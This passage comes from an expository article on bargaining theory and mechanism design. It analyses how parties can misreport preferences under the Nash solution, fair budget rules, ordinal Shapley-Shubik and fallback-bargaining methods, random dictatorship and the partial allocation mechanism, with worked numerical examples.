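Other fair rules can do much worse. Under the *maximum payment rule*, each voter controls an equal share of the budget. The rule repeatedly gives the project with the most remaining supporters all of their shares, then removes those voters from the count. Suppose that of 100 voters, 47 approve only the park, 3 the park and the pool, 48 the pool and the library, and 2 only the library. The pool is funded first because it has the most supporters, 51. Only 2 of the library's supporters then remain, so the library gets 2 percent of the budget.

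If one of the two library voters also approves the park, the park ties with the pool at 51. If the tie goes to the park, the rule removes all of the park's supporters, and the remaining 49 voters all give their shares to the library. The insincere approval raises that voter's utility from 2 percent to 49 percent. The ratios of this rule and the *fair utilitarian rule*, which is also based on equal individual shares, grow in proportion to the number of voters. The ratio of the *egalitarian rule*, which makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, grows with the number of projects.

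Aziz and colleagues also proved that 2 is the best possible ratio for several broad classes of rules. One class is the rules that satisfy *average fair share*, which requires that if a group of voters all approve some project, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate. Another is the rules that apply the same strictly concave function to each voter's utility and maximize the sum, so adjusting the Nash formula slightly won't lower the ratio. A designer can lower it by mixing the Nash division with an equal split among all projects. With ten projects, one such mixture has a ratio of at most 4/3, but it divides only one eleventh of the money by the Nash rule.

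Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also simulated elections, using three statistical models of how ballots arise. With 100 voters and ten projects, someone could gain by lying under the Nash rule in practically every election. The voter with the most to gain added between 11 and 18 percent on average, and the largest gains were typically around 50 percent. Under the egalitarian rule, that average was about 74 percent, and in one election under the maximum payment rule, a 37-fold gain was possible. The fair utilitarian rule did slightly better than the Nash rule on average, though its worst cases usually reached a factor of two or three. These figures assume a liar who knows every other ballot and can compute the best response, and Aziz and colleagues suggest that the effort this takes may outweigh the gain.

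### Declaring outcomes worse than no agreement

With two parties, a limit of 2 is compatible with Stuart Armstrong's argument that a liar who knows the other party's preferences can obtain almost any outcome. Before lying, a party already gets at least half of the most it could get from any agreement the other would accept, so even taking everything would at most double its gain. The victim fares better in the budget model, where an honest party facing one liar keeps at least half of its maximum. Armstrong's victim ends up with barely more than it would get from disagreement.

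With more parties, the liar's own gain differs too. When ten risk-neutral parties divide one unit and all get nothing if they disagree, honesty gives each of them 0.1. If one party invents an outside offer worth 0.98, it declares every smaller share to be worse than no deal, and the Nash solution gives it 0.982, nearly ten times as much. If negative utilities are forbidden, the liar can still declare that anything less than the whole unit is worthless, but the Nash solution is then a lottery that gives the liar a one in ten chance of getting everything, so its expected share remains 0.1.

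The two settings differ in whether a party can declare outcomes worse than no agreement. Both allow the liar to know everyone else's preferences and to lie about strength of preference. The proof of the limit fails without the ban on negative utilities, because its second step relies on the liar's own ratio being at least zero. Without the ban, a liar can declare the others' preferred division far worse than no agreement, which removes any cap on what the others can lose.

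The ban also makes mutual lying safer. With two parties, each can guarantee itself half of its maximum by reporting honestly, so no equilibrium can leave either with less. Without the ban, in Armstrong's analysis, two parties who both lie usually reach no deal.

*Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* gives a milder example of the same weakness, a lottery in which a false report raises a participant's utility from 1/2 to 11/20. Five people are to receive five objects, and if they disagree, each gets an object at random. Persons 1 and 2 accept only the first object, persons 3 and 4 accept only the second, and person 5 accepts the other three. If everyone reports honestly, each of the first four people has a 1/2 chance of getting an acceptable object.

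Person 2 then claims to accept the second object too. This raises person 2's declared disagreement utility from 1/5 to 2/5, so the Nash solution measures person 2's gain from a higher starting point. It gives person 2 an 11/20 chance of the first object and a 1/10 chance of the second, which person 2 doesn't want. If the rule measured every gain from zero instead, person 2 wouldn't benefit from this lie. No other lie would help either when people sort objects only into acceptable and worthless.

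The limit of 2 therefore protects parties dividing something that benefits them all, such as a grant or an inheritance. It doesn't cover a treaty, a custody arrangement or a barter in which each side gives something up, because some possible agreements are worse than no agreement, and an honest party has to be able to say so. An arbitrator could exclude every outcome that anyone might plausibly reject, but in a barter this would remove nearly every exchange.

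### Games for parties who know each other

Neighbors or business partners may know each other's preferences well even if the arbitrator knows nothing about them. The arbitrator can then replace the reports with a game whose equilibrium is the Nash solution for the parties' true utilities. Howard (1992), in *A social choice rule and its implementation in perfect equilibrium*, designed such a game, and Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, proposed one that works for a family of solutions.

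The game needs several stages. Suppose A comes to dread disagreement more, while its utilities for its current share and anything better stay the same. Every outcome A ranked below its current share still ranks below it. If both parties move only once and at the same time, neither has gained a reason to change its move, so the old agreement remains an equilibrium. But the Nash solution now gives A a smaller share, so no game with a single simultaneous move can always produce the Nash solution.

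In Miyagawa's game, utility runs from 0 for disagreement to 1 for a party's favorite outcome.

1. Party 1 names two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each party, that add up to at least 1.
2. Party 2 agrees to them or replaces them with another pair that has the same product. Party 2 moves next if it agreed, and party 1 moves next if it did not.
3. The party whose turn it is either proposes an outcome or quits. If it quits, it gets its favorite outcome with a probability equal to its own number, and otherwise there is disagreement.
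4. The other party accepts the proposal or rejects it. If it rejects, it gets its own favorite outcome with a probability equal to its own number, and otherwise there is disagreement.

Each number is thus the utility that a party can secure by quitting or rejecting. Suppose the parties are dividing one unit, and each party's utility is the square root of its share. An even split gives each a utility of 0.71, and the product of the two utilities, 0.5, is the highest possible. If party 1 names 0.8 for itself and 0.6 for party 2, party 2 replaces these with 0.6 and 0.8, which have the same product. Party 1 must then offer party 2 a utility of 0.8, which leaves party 1 with only 0.6.

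Party 1 does worse by being greedier. If it names 0.8 for both, no division can give them utilities with a product that high. Party 2 agrees, quits, and takes the whole unit with probability 0.8, leaving party 1 with nothing. Party 1 does best by naming 0.71 for both, which leads to the even split. The arbitrator does not need either party to declare a utility function, and neither has done so.

Hagiwara (2020), in *Subgame-perfect implementation of bargaining solutions*, found an error in Miyagawa's main theorem and constructed two games that achieve Miyagawa's aim. Samejima (2005), in *A Note on Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, extended the approach to more than two parties. Another approach starts from a well-known model in which two parties take turns making offers and the equilibrium comes close to the Nash solution. Duman and Trockel (2016), in *On non-cooperative foundation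 and implementation of the Nash solution*, modified this model so that the equilibrium payoffs match the solution exactly.

All this depends on the parties knowing each other's preferences accurately. Party 1 has to know the highest feasible product, and a slight overestimate can leave it with nothing. Armstrong's liar knows the victim's preferences, but the victim does not know the liar's, so the game does not protect that victim. The arbitrator must also carry out the disagreement lotteries when they come up, even though both parties would then prefer to reopen the talks.

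### Ignorance and large numbers

Knowing little about each other may itself restrain the parties from lying. Armstrong's post *lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem* leaves open how exploitable a bargain is when both sides hide their utilities. A simple case gives an idea of the effect's size.

Two risk-neutral parties, A and B, are dividing one unit. A has no outside offer. B is honest and has an outside offer worth r, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If A claims an outside offer worth d, the Nash solution gives A a share of (1 + d − r)/2 when d + r is at most 1, and there is no deal otherwise. An honest A gets 1/4 on average. A liar who knows r claims slightly less than 1 − r and gets almost everything above B's outside offer, or about 1/2 on average.

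A liar who doesn't know r expects (1 − d)(1 + 3d)/4, which is highest at d = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. Not knowing r cuts the average profit from lying from 1/4 to 1/12. B's average gain over its alternative still falls from 1/4 to 1/9, but an informed liar would have left B with no gain. Lying without knowing r also prevents some deals, which loses one ninth of the total gains.

Now suppose both parties have private alternatives, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and both can lie about them. In one equilibrium, any party with a chance of a deal claims an alternative worth 1/4 plus two thirds of its true value. The parties agree whenever the true gain from agreement is at least 1/4, and realize about 84 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of trade between a buyer and a seller implies that no procedure can do better in this case without a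 subsidy.

A party that has to make a single claim to many counterparts is limited in a similar way. Someone who announces one invented offer to a crowd of people like B faces the same calculation as someone who meets one B and knows only the odds. The best claim is again 1/3, and a third of the crowd walks away.

Neither protection works against a lie that needs no tailoring, such as a cautious party's claim to be risk-neutral when the parties are dividing one good. In a larger group, the liar gains proportionally more. Against one risk-neutral party, the claim raises A's share by half. Among 99 risk-neutral parties, it nearly doubles A's share, from 0.503 percent to 1 percent, while each of the others loses only about half a percent of their share, which is too little to be worth investigating.

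## Bargaining solutions that use only rankings

An arbitrator can make a false claim of risk neutrality worthless by adopting a rule that takes no account of attitudes to risk.

A bargaining rule has *ordinal invariance* if its choice depends only on how the parties rank the outcomes. Suppose each party i replaces its utility u_i with φ_i(u_i), where φ_i is any increasing function and can differ between parties. If the rule selected the utilities (u_1, …, u_n) before, it must now select (φ_1(u_1), …, φ_n(u_n)), which represent the same outcome. Nash required this only for functions of the form au + b with a positive a.

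### The impossibility for two parties

Shapley showed in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, a 1967 conference paper published in 1969, that ordinal invariance rules out almost all bargaining solutions for two parties. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit, and their utilities, x and y, are their shares. The efficient agreements lie on the line x + y = 1, and disagreement is at (0, 0).

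Now replace A's utility x with x² and B's utility y with 1 − (1 − y)². Both functions are increasing between 0 and 1, so the rankings stay the same. On the line y = 1 − x, A's new utility is x² and B's is 1 − x², so the two still add up to 1. Disagreement is still at (0, 0). Individual agreements have moved along the line, with an even split now at (1/4, 3/4), but an arbitrator who sees only utilities faces the same problem as before.

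A rule that picked (1/2, 1/2) the first time must therefore pick it again. But in the new numbers, A has a utility of 1/2 when its share is about 0.71, up from 0.5. Nobody's ranking has changed, so the rule is not ordinally invariant. The same argument rules out every efficient point except the two ends, where one party gets everything, because x = x² only at 0 and 1.

Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, list four ordinal solutions for two parties and credit Shapley with proving that there are no others. Two give one party the most it can get and leave the other at its disagreement utility. The third always selects disagreement. The fourth gives both parties their maximum at once, which is impossible.

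Shapley concluded that rankings are inadequate for a theory of bargaining, because bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". His reprinted paper, *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, adds that the argument doesn't rely on probabilities and allows some utility systems between the ordinal and the cardinal. One such system lets any increasing function transform the utilities, provided the same function is applied to both parties. If disagreement gives both parties zero utility, a rule that equalizes their utilities picks the same outcome after the transformation. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) showed that four conditions, including a weak form of efficiency and a gain for both parties, force a solution to equalize the parties' gains on some pair of utility scales. The arbitrator then needs a scale for comparing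 one party's gain with the other's, and parties who supply that scale can misstate it.

### The Shapley-Shubik solution for three parties

Shapley's argument fails when a third party joins. Let A, B and C divide one unit, so that efficient agreements satisfy x + y + z = 1. If A's utility is squared, B's must change as before to preserve the trade-off between A and B when C gets nothing. C's must change in the same way to preserve the trade-off between A and C. But these two changes upset the trade-off between B and C, because an even split between them now gives each a utility of 3/4, and the total is no longer 1. Any relabeling that preserves all three trade-offs must leave a utility of 1/2 unchanged, so an ordinal rule can start from that point.

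Shapley used this to construct a solution that Martin Shubik published in 1982 and that economists now usually call the *Shapley-Shubik solution*. Let d = (d₁, d₂, d₃) be the disagreement point. Find the point p = (p₁, p₂, p₃) for which

(d₁, p₂, p₃), (p₁, d₂, p₃) and (p₁, p₂, d₃)

are all efficient agreements. Here p₁ is a utility that party 1 could obtain in a deal with either of the others while the party left out stays at its disagreement utility. The same holds for p₂ and p₃. Exactly one such point exists. Now treat p as a new disagreement point, find the next point in the same way, and continue. The solution is the limit of the sequence.

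When the parties divide one unit, the first step requires 0 + p + p = 1, so each coordinate is 1/2. The next requires 1/2 + 2p = 1, which gives 1/4. The sequence runs 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. Each value is half of 1 minus the previous value, so the distance from 1/3 halves at every step. Only the limit, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is both feasible and efficient. The intermediate points are not agreements. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), for example, the parties would be sharing one and a half units.

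*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) defines the sequence by the same three conditions and obtains the same values for this problem. *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players* (Samet and Safra, 2005) calls p the *ground point* of d but otherwise uses the same construction.

The steps depend only on which outcomes are efficient and on when two outcomes give a party the same utility, and relabeling utilities affects neither. Suppose C is risk-averse and has utility √z for a share z, while A and B are risk-neutral. At the first step, C's coordinate is √(1/2) instead of 1/2, but it still represents half the unit. The limit still gives each party a third. The Nash solution would give an honest C only a fifth, and C could raise this to a third by claiming to be risk-neutral. The Shapley-Shubik solution gives C a third whatever C claims about risk,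 so C gains nothing by lying about it.

### Which of Nash's requirements survive

The Shapley-Shubik solution is efficient and treats parties in identical positions identically, as Nash required. It strengthens his requirement that the zero and unit of each party's utility scale make no difference. It can't fully meet his requirement that removing unchosen outcomes should not change the choice. Kıbrıs shows that no ordinally invariant rule can meet this requirement while also being efficient and treating identically placed parties identically.

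Kıbrıs's example starts with three parties whose utilities can be any non-negative amounts totaling at most 24, so the solution is (8, 8, 8). He then removes some agreements that give party 1 less than the others, including (0, 12, 12). If party 1 gets nothing and the other two get equal amounts, they can now get at most 10 each. The agreement (8, 8, 8) is still available and still has the highest product of utilities. But the construction now starts by finding (14, 10, 10) instead of (12, 12, 12), and it converges to about (10.7, 6.7, 6.7). Kıbrıs thinks it reasonable for party 1 to benefit, since it did worse than the others in every agreement that was removed.

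He therefore weakens the requirement. The agreement must stay the same only if the smaller problem still contains the original solution and all the efficient agreements used to construct it, three for each step. The Shapley-Shubik solution is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with ordinal invariance, efficiency and symmetry. The condition is also as strong as it can be. In the example, the solution moves even though (0, 12, 12) is the only agreement from the construction that disappears.

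Kıbrıs's *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining* (2004) gives another characterization, replacing the condition on unchosen outcomes with a restricted form of *monotonicity*, the idea that new opportunities shouldn't hurt anyone. A family of efficient, ordinally invariant rules satisfies it, and the Shapley-Shubik solution is the only symmetric one. A stronger form of monotonicity leaves only dictatorial rules.

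### More than three parties

With four or more parties, a ground point always exists, but there may be several, and choosing one arbitrarily could favor some party or make the result depend on the utility numbers. Safra and Samet solve this by setting each party's utility separately. The next point gives each party its lowest utility among the ground points if the current point is below the efficient surface, and its highest if the current point is above. The resulting point need not be a ground point, but the construction is still ordinal because relabeling utilities doesn't change which is lowest or highest. It also converges to an efficient agreement, and with three parties it gives the Shapley-Shubik solution.

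Samet and Safra (2005) extend the solution in a different way and obtain a continuum of rules that are all ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric, so an arbitrator can't select a rule using these three properties alone. The choice matters most when the parties are in different positions, because symmetry alone determines the outcome when they are all alike. An arbitrator who has not committed to a rule in advance could look for one that favors a particular party.

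### A bargaining game for three

Three parties who know one another's preferences can also reach the Shapley-Shubik solution by making offers, without reporting anything to an arbitrator. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) presents a game in which A proposes an agreement to B. If B rejects it, a round passes, and C decides whether to take B's place or let B make the next proposal. If B accepts, C can try to break up the deal with a counterproposal to A or B.

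If the party that C approaches accepts the counterproposal, it becomes final unless the party left out demands a new round. If the party that C approaches prefers the original deal, its partner in that deal may make one last offer. If that offer is accepted, C can veto it, which leaves everyone at the disagreement point. If the original deal stands, C can demand a new round. After a fixed number of rounds, the game ends in disagreement.

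When the parties are dividing one unit, the equilibrium shares are as follows.

| Rounds available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 5/16 |

With one round, A offers B half and B accepts. C then offers A half, leaving B out, and A accepts. B gets nothing because there is no further round for B to demand. As the number of rounds increases, all three shares approach 1/3. In short negotiations, the shares therefore depend heavily on the number of rounds and on who plays which role.

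The equilibrium is unique only if the parties break ties in particular ways. They must prefer an earlier agreement to an equally good later one, and when C is indifferent about which party to approach, C must sometimes make the choice that is worst for A. Vidal-Puga uses no chance moves, such as drawing lots for who proposes first, because the parties' rankings of sure outcomes don't determine how they would value a lottery.

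### Two parties choosing from a list

Shapley's impossibility result for two parties assumes that the efficient agreements form a continuous curve and that the arbitrator sees only utilities. Neither assumption holds when the parties choose from a finite list. If party A ranks an option above exactly six others, no order-preserving change to A's utilities can alter that number, so the arbitrator can use it.

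In *Fallback bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour (2001) study a procedure in which both parties rank the options. The arbitrator looks first at their favorites, then at their top two, then at their top three, and stops as soon as some option appears on both lists. In *Reason-Based Choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) give an equivalent definition. Each option gets a score from each party, equal to the number of options that party ranks below it, and the rule chooses the option whose lower score is highest. They also note that this outcome has a basis in a bargaining procedure similar to one that the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service recommends to disputing parties.

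Suppose a union and an employer are choosing an arbitrator from five candidates, and these are their true rankings:

| Rank | Union | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | Clark |
| 2 | Brown | Brown |
| 3 | Clark | Adams |
| 4 | Evans | Evans |
| 5 | Davis | Davis |

If both are honest, they agree on Brown at the second step. But the union can get Adams by submitting the order Adams, Davis, Evans, Brown, Clark. The two sides then have no candidate in common in their top two, and only Adams is in both top threes. The employer can get Clark with a matching lie. If both lie this way, each lists Davis second, and Davis wins even though both actually rank him last. Brams and Kilgour compare such situations to the game of Chicken and suggest that the risk of getting the outcome both like least may deter lying, especially when the parties are unsure of each other's preferences.

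Two lists of three names out of five must overlap, so an honest party always gets one of its top three, which limits the harm from lying. A liar who knows the employer's ranking can get its favorite of the employer's top three by listing the other two names first and that favorite third. This is Armstrong's strategy for exploiting the Nash solution, but here it works only for options in the top half of the victim's ranking, including the middle one.

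This protection disappears if the parties may declare options worse than no agreement, as Brams and Kilgour allow in one version. The union can then claim that every arbitrator except Adams is worse than none. The employer's list lengthens until it includes Adams, so the union gets Adams as long as the employer prefers him to an impasse. The limit of 2 on what a liar can gain under the Nash rule also depends on barring such declarations.

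### Two parties choosing from a continuous range

In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) extend counting options to continuous ranges. They use the share of the range that a party ranks below an outcome instead of the number of options ranked below it. The compromise is the outcome that maximizes the lower of the two parties' shares.

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and one party wants the lowest possible number while the other wants the highest. The low party ranks a share 1 − x of the options as worse than x, and the high party ranks a share x as worse. These shares are equal at 1/2, which is the compromise regardless of how fast either party's utility rises. If the number is one party's share of one unit, the compromise is an equal split, whatever attitudes to risk the parties report.

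The parties can reach the compromise without reporting preferences. The first party offers a set of options. The second either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must pick. If the low party offers only the numbers up to 0.3, the high party does best to reply with those from 0.7 upward, and the low party then picks 0.7. If the low party offers everything up to 0.6, the high party takes 0.6. The low party's best offer is everything up to 1/2, and the high party takes 1/2. The arbitrator doesn't need to know either party's preferences, but as in other games of this kind, the parties need to know each other's.

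The scale doesn't come from the parties, so they can't distort it by misstating how strongly they feel. But whoever defines the range can influence the result. Echenique and Núñez prove that, by giving parts of the range different weights, a designer can make any efficient outcome the compromise, provided it isn't a favorite of either party. Finite lists have the same problem. If a union and an employer choose an hourly wage from the whole dollar amounts between $20 and $30, fallback bargaining gives $25. If the union gets the half-dollar amounts between $26 and $30 added, the result is $26.50. Brams and Kilgour recommend fallback bargaining when someone can produce a set of reasonable alternatives. The arbitrator has to make sure that nobody with a stake in the result controls that set.

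### The lies that remain

A party can still gain by misreporting its ranking under an ordinal rule, as Gibbard's theorems lead one to expect. Suppose the options are again the numbers from 0 to 1, the first party wants 0, and the second truly wants 1/2 and dislikes moves away from it equally in either direction. Echenique and Núñez calculate that the compromise is 1/3. If the second party wanted 1, the compromise would be 1/2. So if an arbitrator computes the compromise from reports, the second party can get exactly what it wants by claiming to want 1.

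A party can also lie about where it ranks disagreement. When three parties divide one unit, party A can invent an outside offer worth 0.2. The Shapley-Shubik construction then starts from (0.2, 0, 0) and converges to about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27), so A's share rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The Nash solution gives the same shares if everyone is risk-neutral, so switching to an ordinal rule does not protect against this lie.

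When parties divide a single good, an arbitrator knows their full rankings if everyone wants a larger share and their outside options are public, for example because everyone knows that they get nothing if talks fail. An ordinal rule uses only these rankings, so it leaves the parties nothing useful to lie about. With several goods, knowing that each party wants more of everything doesn't settle its ranking, because one party may prefer two bottles of wine to one wheel of cheese while another prefers the cheese.

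Attitudes to risk also matter again if the outcomes are themselves lotteries, because they determine how a party ranks lotteries. Echenique and Núñez apply their compromise to two parties choosing a lottery over outcomes a, b and c. The outcomes have utilities of 1, m and 0 for party 1, and 0, n and 1 for party 2, where m and n are both between 0 and 1/2. An even lottery between a and c is better for both parties than b, so an efficient lottery never selects b. It selects a with some probability t, and c otherwise.

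The set of all lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as a triangle, and the share of it that a party prefers to a given lottery is an area. For party 1 this share is (1 − t)²/(1 − m), and for party 2 it is t²/(1 − n). The compromise makes them equal, so

t = 1/(1 + √((1 − m)/(1 − n))).

If m and n are both 0.1, t is 1/2. If party 1 claims that m is 0.4, t rises to about 0.55, although b still has no chance of being selected. Party 1 gains under the ordinal rule by exaggerating how much it likes b, because this enlarges the set of lotteries it seems to prefer to an even one. The same lie about risk would not affect the Nash solution if disagreement were as bad for each party as its least favorite outcome, because the solution would then be an even lottery between a and c whether m was reported as 0.1 or 0.4.

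### What ignoring strength of preference costs

Suppose two parties are choosing among a, b and c. One ranks them in that order, the other ranks them in the reverse order, and disagreement is as bad for each as its last choice. Fallback bargaining selects b. If b gives each party 90 percent of the utility of its favorite, b is an excellent compromise. If b gives each party only 5 percent, both would much prefer to toss a coin between a and c, which would give each an expected 50 percent. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these rankings must give the same answer in both. The Nash solution selects b in the first case and the coin toss in the second.

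*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) makes a similar point, that ordinal transformations filter out useful information about attitudes to risk. But if the parties are going to lie about risk, the arbitrator may not have that information anyway. When two parties divide a single good by the Nash rule and neither may claim to enjoy risk, their lies lead to an even split. An ordinal compromise produces the same split from honest reports, so in that case its outcome is no worse than that of the Nash rule with lying.

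Researchers have measured the loss more generally for elections in which a voter's cost is the distance to the winning candidate, either on a map or across a range of political views. Suppose a council must choose between two sites for a clinic, 2 km apart. Half the residents live at the north site and half live about midway but slightly nearer the south site, so the vote is tied. The average distance to the clinic would be about 1.5 km if the council chose the south site and 0.5 km if it chose the north. But if the voters for the south site lived beside it and the others lived about midway, the rankings would be the same and the south site would be the better choice.

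The example illustrates a general limit that Frank and Peters (2026) report in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*. No deterministic rule based only on rankings can guarantee a total distance below three times the lowest possible, and some rules achieve this factor of three. Randomized ranking rules can do somewhat better, but none can guarantee a factor below about 2.11.

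Frank and Peters also studied a version of fallback bargaining for larger groups that stops as soon as at least half the voters have reached the same option. They proved that its total distance is at most five times the minimum, improving on an earlier bound of 11.

With only two parties, any efficient choice has a total distance within a factor of three of the lowest possible, even if it is one party's favorite. Because the choice is efficient, at least one party, say A, likes it at least as much as the option with the lowest total distance (the optimum). B's distance to the choice then exceeds B's distance to the optimum by at most twice A's distance to the optimum, so the total at most triples. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer fallback bargaining to letting one party decide. It also holds only if each party's dislike of an option behaves like a distance. In the choice among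 a, b and c, where it need not, b can be worth arbitrarily little to both parties and fallback bargaining will still select it.

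## Randomizing the choice or withholding part of the gains

An ordinal rule still lets a party gain by lying about its ranking. An arbitrator can prevent this by letting chance decide whose preferences count, or by making each party give something up in return for what it claims. Either way, the parties usually lose part of what the Nash solution would give them if everyone were honest.

### Drawing a party by lot

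Under a random dictatorship, each party names its favorite outcome and a fair draw decides whose choice takes effect. With n parties, naming an outcome adds 1/n to its chance of winning, whatever the others name. A party that lies moves this 1/n from its favorite to an outcome it likes less, so lying can only hurt that party. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, prove this without assuming that parties compare lotteries by expected utility. Armstrong's liar therefore gains nothing from knowing the victim's preferences.

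Random dictatorship can leave both parties much worse off than a compromise would. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.9) to A and B, and disagreement is worth nothing to either. Random dictatorship never selects the compromise, just as it never selected the second choice shared by the 1,000 voters, and it gives each party 0.5 on average. The Nash solution would select the compromise and give each party 0.9.

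The loss is smaller when parties are indifferent among several favorites. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) describes the conditional utilitarian rule, discussed earlier as a way to divide a budget, as a variant of random dictatorship. Each voter's share of the probability goes to the most popular of that voter's favorites.

An arbitrator might also want to protect the loser of the draw by letting the winner choose only among outcomes the loser prefers to disagreement. This works if everyone knows which outcomes those are. If the arbitrator has to ask, the loser, B, can declare everything except its own favorite unacceptable, and the winner, A, must then choose between B's favorite and no deal.

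### Agreeing before the draw

Heitzig and Simmons add a second ballot to recover the compromise. Each voter names one option on a consensus ballot and a favorite on a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the favorite on a randomly drawn fallback ballot wins. In the example above, A and B can both name the compromise and get 0.9, but if either refuses, both get only the lottery.

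Their example has ten voters. Six favor the status quo, four favor a motion to change it, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favorite. If the status quo stays or the majority decides when the voters fail to agree, the six have a reason to block the amendment. With a random fallback, blocking it would give the original motion a 40 percent chance of passing, so the six do better by agreeing to the amendment.

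Voters can safely be honest on the fallback ballot, but they have to coordinate on the consensus ballot. A voter who expects two others to name something else has no reason to name the compromise, so there are many equilibria in which the compromise fails. Heitzig and Simmons show that these equilibria disappear if groups of voters can plan their ballots together. Coordination is harder when there are two compromises, worth (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9) to the two parties. Both parties prefer either compromise to the draw, but each may hold out for the one it likes better, so they again have to bargain.

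### Paying with the chance of a favorite

Another way to reach a compromise is to ask each party how much it values the compromise, under rules that leave a party worse off if it exaggerates. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study two partners choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian first, English second and Chinese last, the other has the opposite ranking, and both rankings are public. Each partner values their favorite at 1, their last choice at 0, and the English restaurant at some t between 0 and 1 that only that partner knows.

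Either favorite gives the partners a total utility of 1, and the English restaurant gives them t₁ + t₂. An arbitrator who wants the highest total should therefore choose English food whenever t₁ + t₂ is above 1.

To learn t, the arbitrator can require a partner who reports a higher t to give up some chance of getting their favorite food. Suppose that reporting a higher t raises the chance of English food by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of that partner's favorite by 5. A partner whose t is 0.6 gains 0.06 and loses 0.05, so that partner benefits from the higher report. A partner whose t is 0.4 gains only 0.04, so that partner does not. If the extra chance of English food came entirely from a partner's last choice, everyone would exaggerate t.

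Börgers and Postl prove that no such scheme can make the ideal rule Bayesian incentive compatible. The reason is easiest to see when each t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the ideal rule, a partner with value t gets English food with probability t. For honesty to be optimal, that partner's expected utility must rise at rate t and reach 1 at t = 1, so it must be (1 + t²)/2. English food supplies t² of this, so the partner's favorite must supply the other (1 − t²)/2, which averages 1/3. Since a favorite is worth 1 to the partner who prefers it, the two favorites would have to be chosen with a total probability of 2/3. This is impossible because English food is chosen half the time, which leaves only 1/2 for the favorites.

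Börgers and Postl computed the best achievable rule numerically for 80 evenly spaced values of t. It matches the ideal rule except that it almost never chooses English food if either partner reports a value below about 0.08. It loses about 0.015 percent of expected total utility, compared with about 14 percent for a random dictatorship. For 100 probability distributions of t, the loss was always below 0.025 percent. The loss can reach about 5 percent if the arbitrator gives one partner's utility more weight than the other's.

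These figures depend on strong assumptions. The arbitrator must know the probability distribution of t, the two values must be independent, and honesty is best only on average. The partners also have no right to opt out. If each could insist on a coin toss between the two favorites, the best rule would choose English food only when t₁ + t₂ exceeded 1.25, and the loss would rise to 2.2 percent.

Strategyproof rules lose more of the ideal total. Postl (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Compromises*, found that in this setting the deterministic strategyproof rules are simple threshold rules, and that only dictatorial rules are both strategyproof and ex post efficient. Heitzig and Simmons's two ballots produce a similar threshold rule, with a coin toss as the fallback. If English food is the only possible compromise, a partner should name it when t is above 1/2, whatever the other partner does. Nobody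 needs to know any probabilities to use this rule. With evenly distributed values, it loses about 3.6 percent of the ideal total and recovers three quarters of what a random dictatorship gives up.

Using strength of preference can also help in cases other than two people with opposed rankings. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, considers votes among three or more options that are interchangeable before the voters learn their preferences. He shows that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule that uses strength of preference can achieve higher total utility than any rule based on rankings.

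### Withholding part of the Nash allocation

When the parties are dividing goods, an arbitrator can withhold some of the goods instead of charging money. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel describe a way to do this, the *partial allocation mechanism*, in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*. Its disagreement point is that each party gets nothing, and it has three steps.

1. Collect the parties' utility functions and compute the Nash allocation.
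2. For each party i, compute the Nash allocation among the others if i were absent.
3. Let party i keep a fraction f_i of its bundle from step 1, where f_i is the product of the others' utilities with i present, divided by the product of their utilities with i absent. Nobody gets the rest.

The product of the others' utilities is never lower without party i, so f_i is at most 1.

Suppose two siblings, A and B, are dividing a year's use of a boat and a cabin. A values the boat at 0.75 and the cabin at 0.25, and B values each at 0.5. The Nash allocation gives A the boat and B the cabin. If A were absent, B would get both and have a utility of 1 instead of 0.5, so A keeps 1/2 of the boat's days. If B were absent, A would have a utility of 1 instead of 0.75, so B keeps 3/4 of the cabin's days. Each sibling ends up with a utility of 0.375.

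Under the plain Nash rule, B could profit by claiming to value the boat at 0.7 and the cabin at 0.3. B would then get 2/7 of the boat's days as well as the cabin, raising B's true utility from 0.5 to about 0.64. But this lie reduces A's utility from 0.75 to about 0.54, so under partial allocation B keeps 54 percent of the larger bundle. B ends up with a utility of 0.34, less than the 0.375 from an honest report.

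The same reasoning applies to any lie. Party i's final utility is its true utility u_i(x) multiplied by the others' declared utilities at the allocation x, divided by a number that i's report can't affect. Party i therefore does best when the numerator is as large as possible. An honest report makes the Nash rule maximize this numerator, so no lie can do better, whatever the others report.

The withheld goods work like a price. By changing its report, a party can get different bundles, but the more a bundle costs the others, the smaller the fraction the party keeps. Taking logarithms makes the comparison exact. The logarithm of party i's final utility is

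log u_i(x*) − [Σ log u_k(x*₋ᵢ) − Σ log u_k(x*)],

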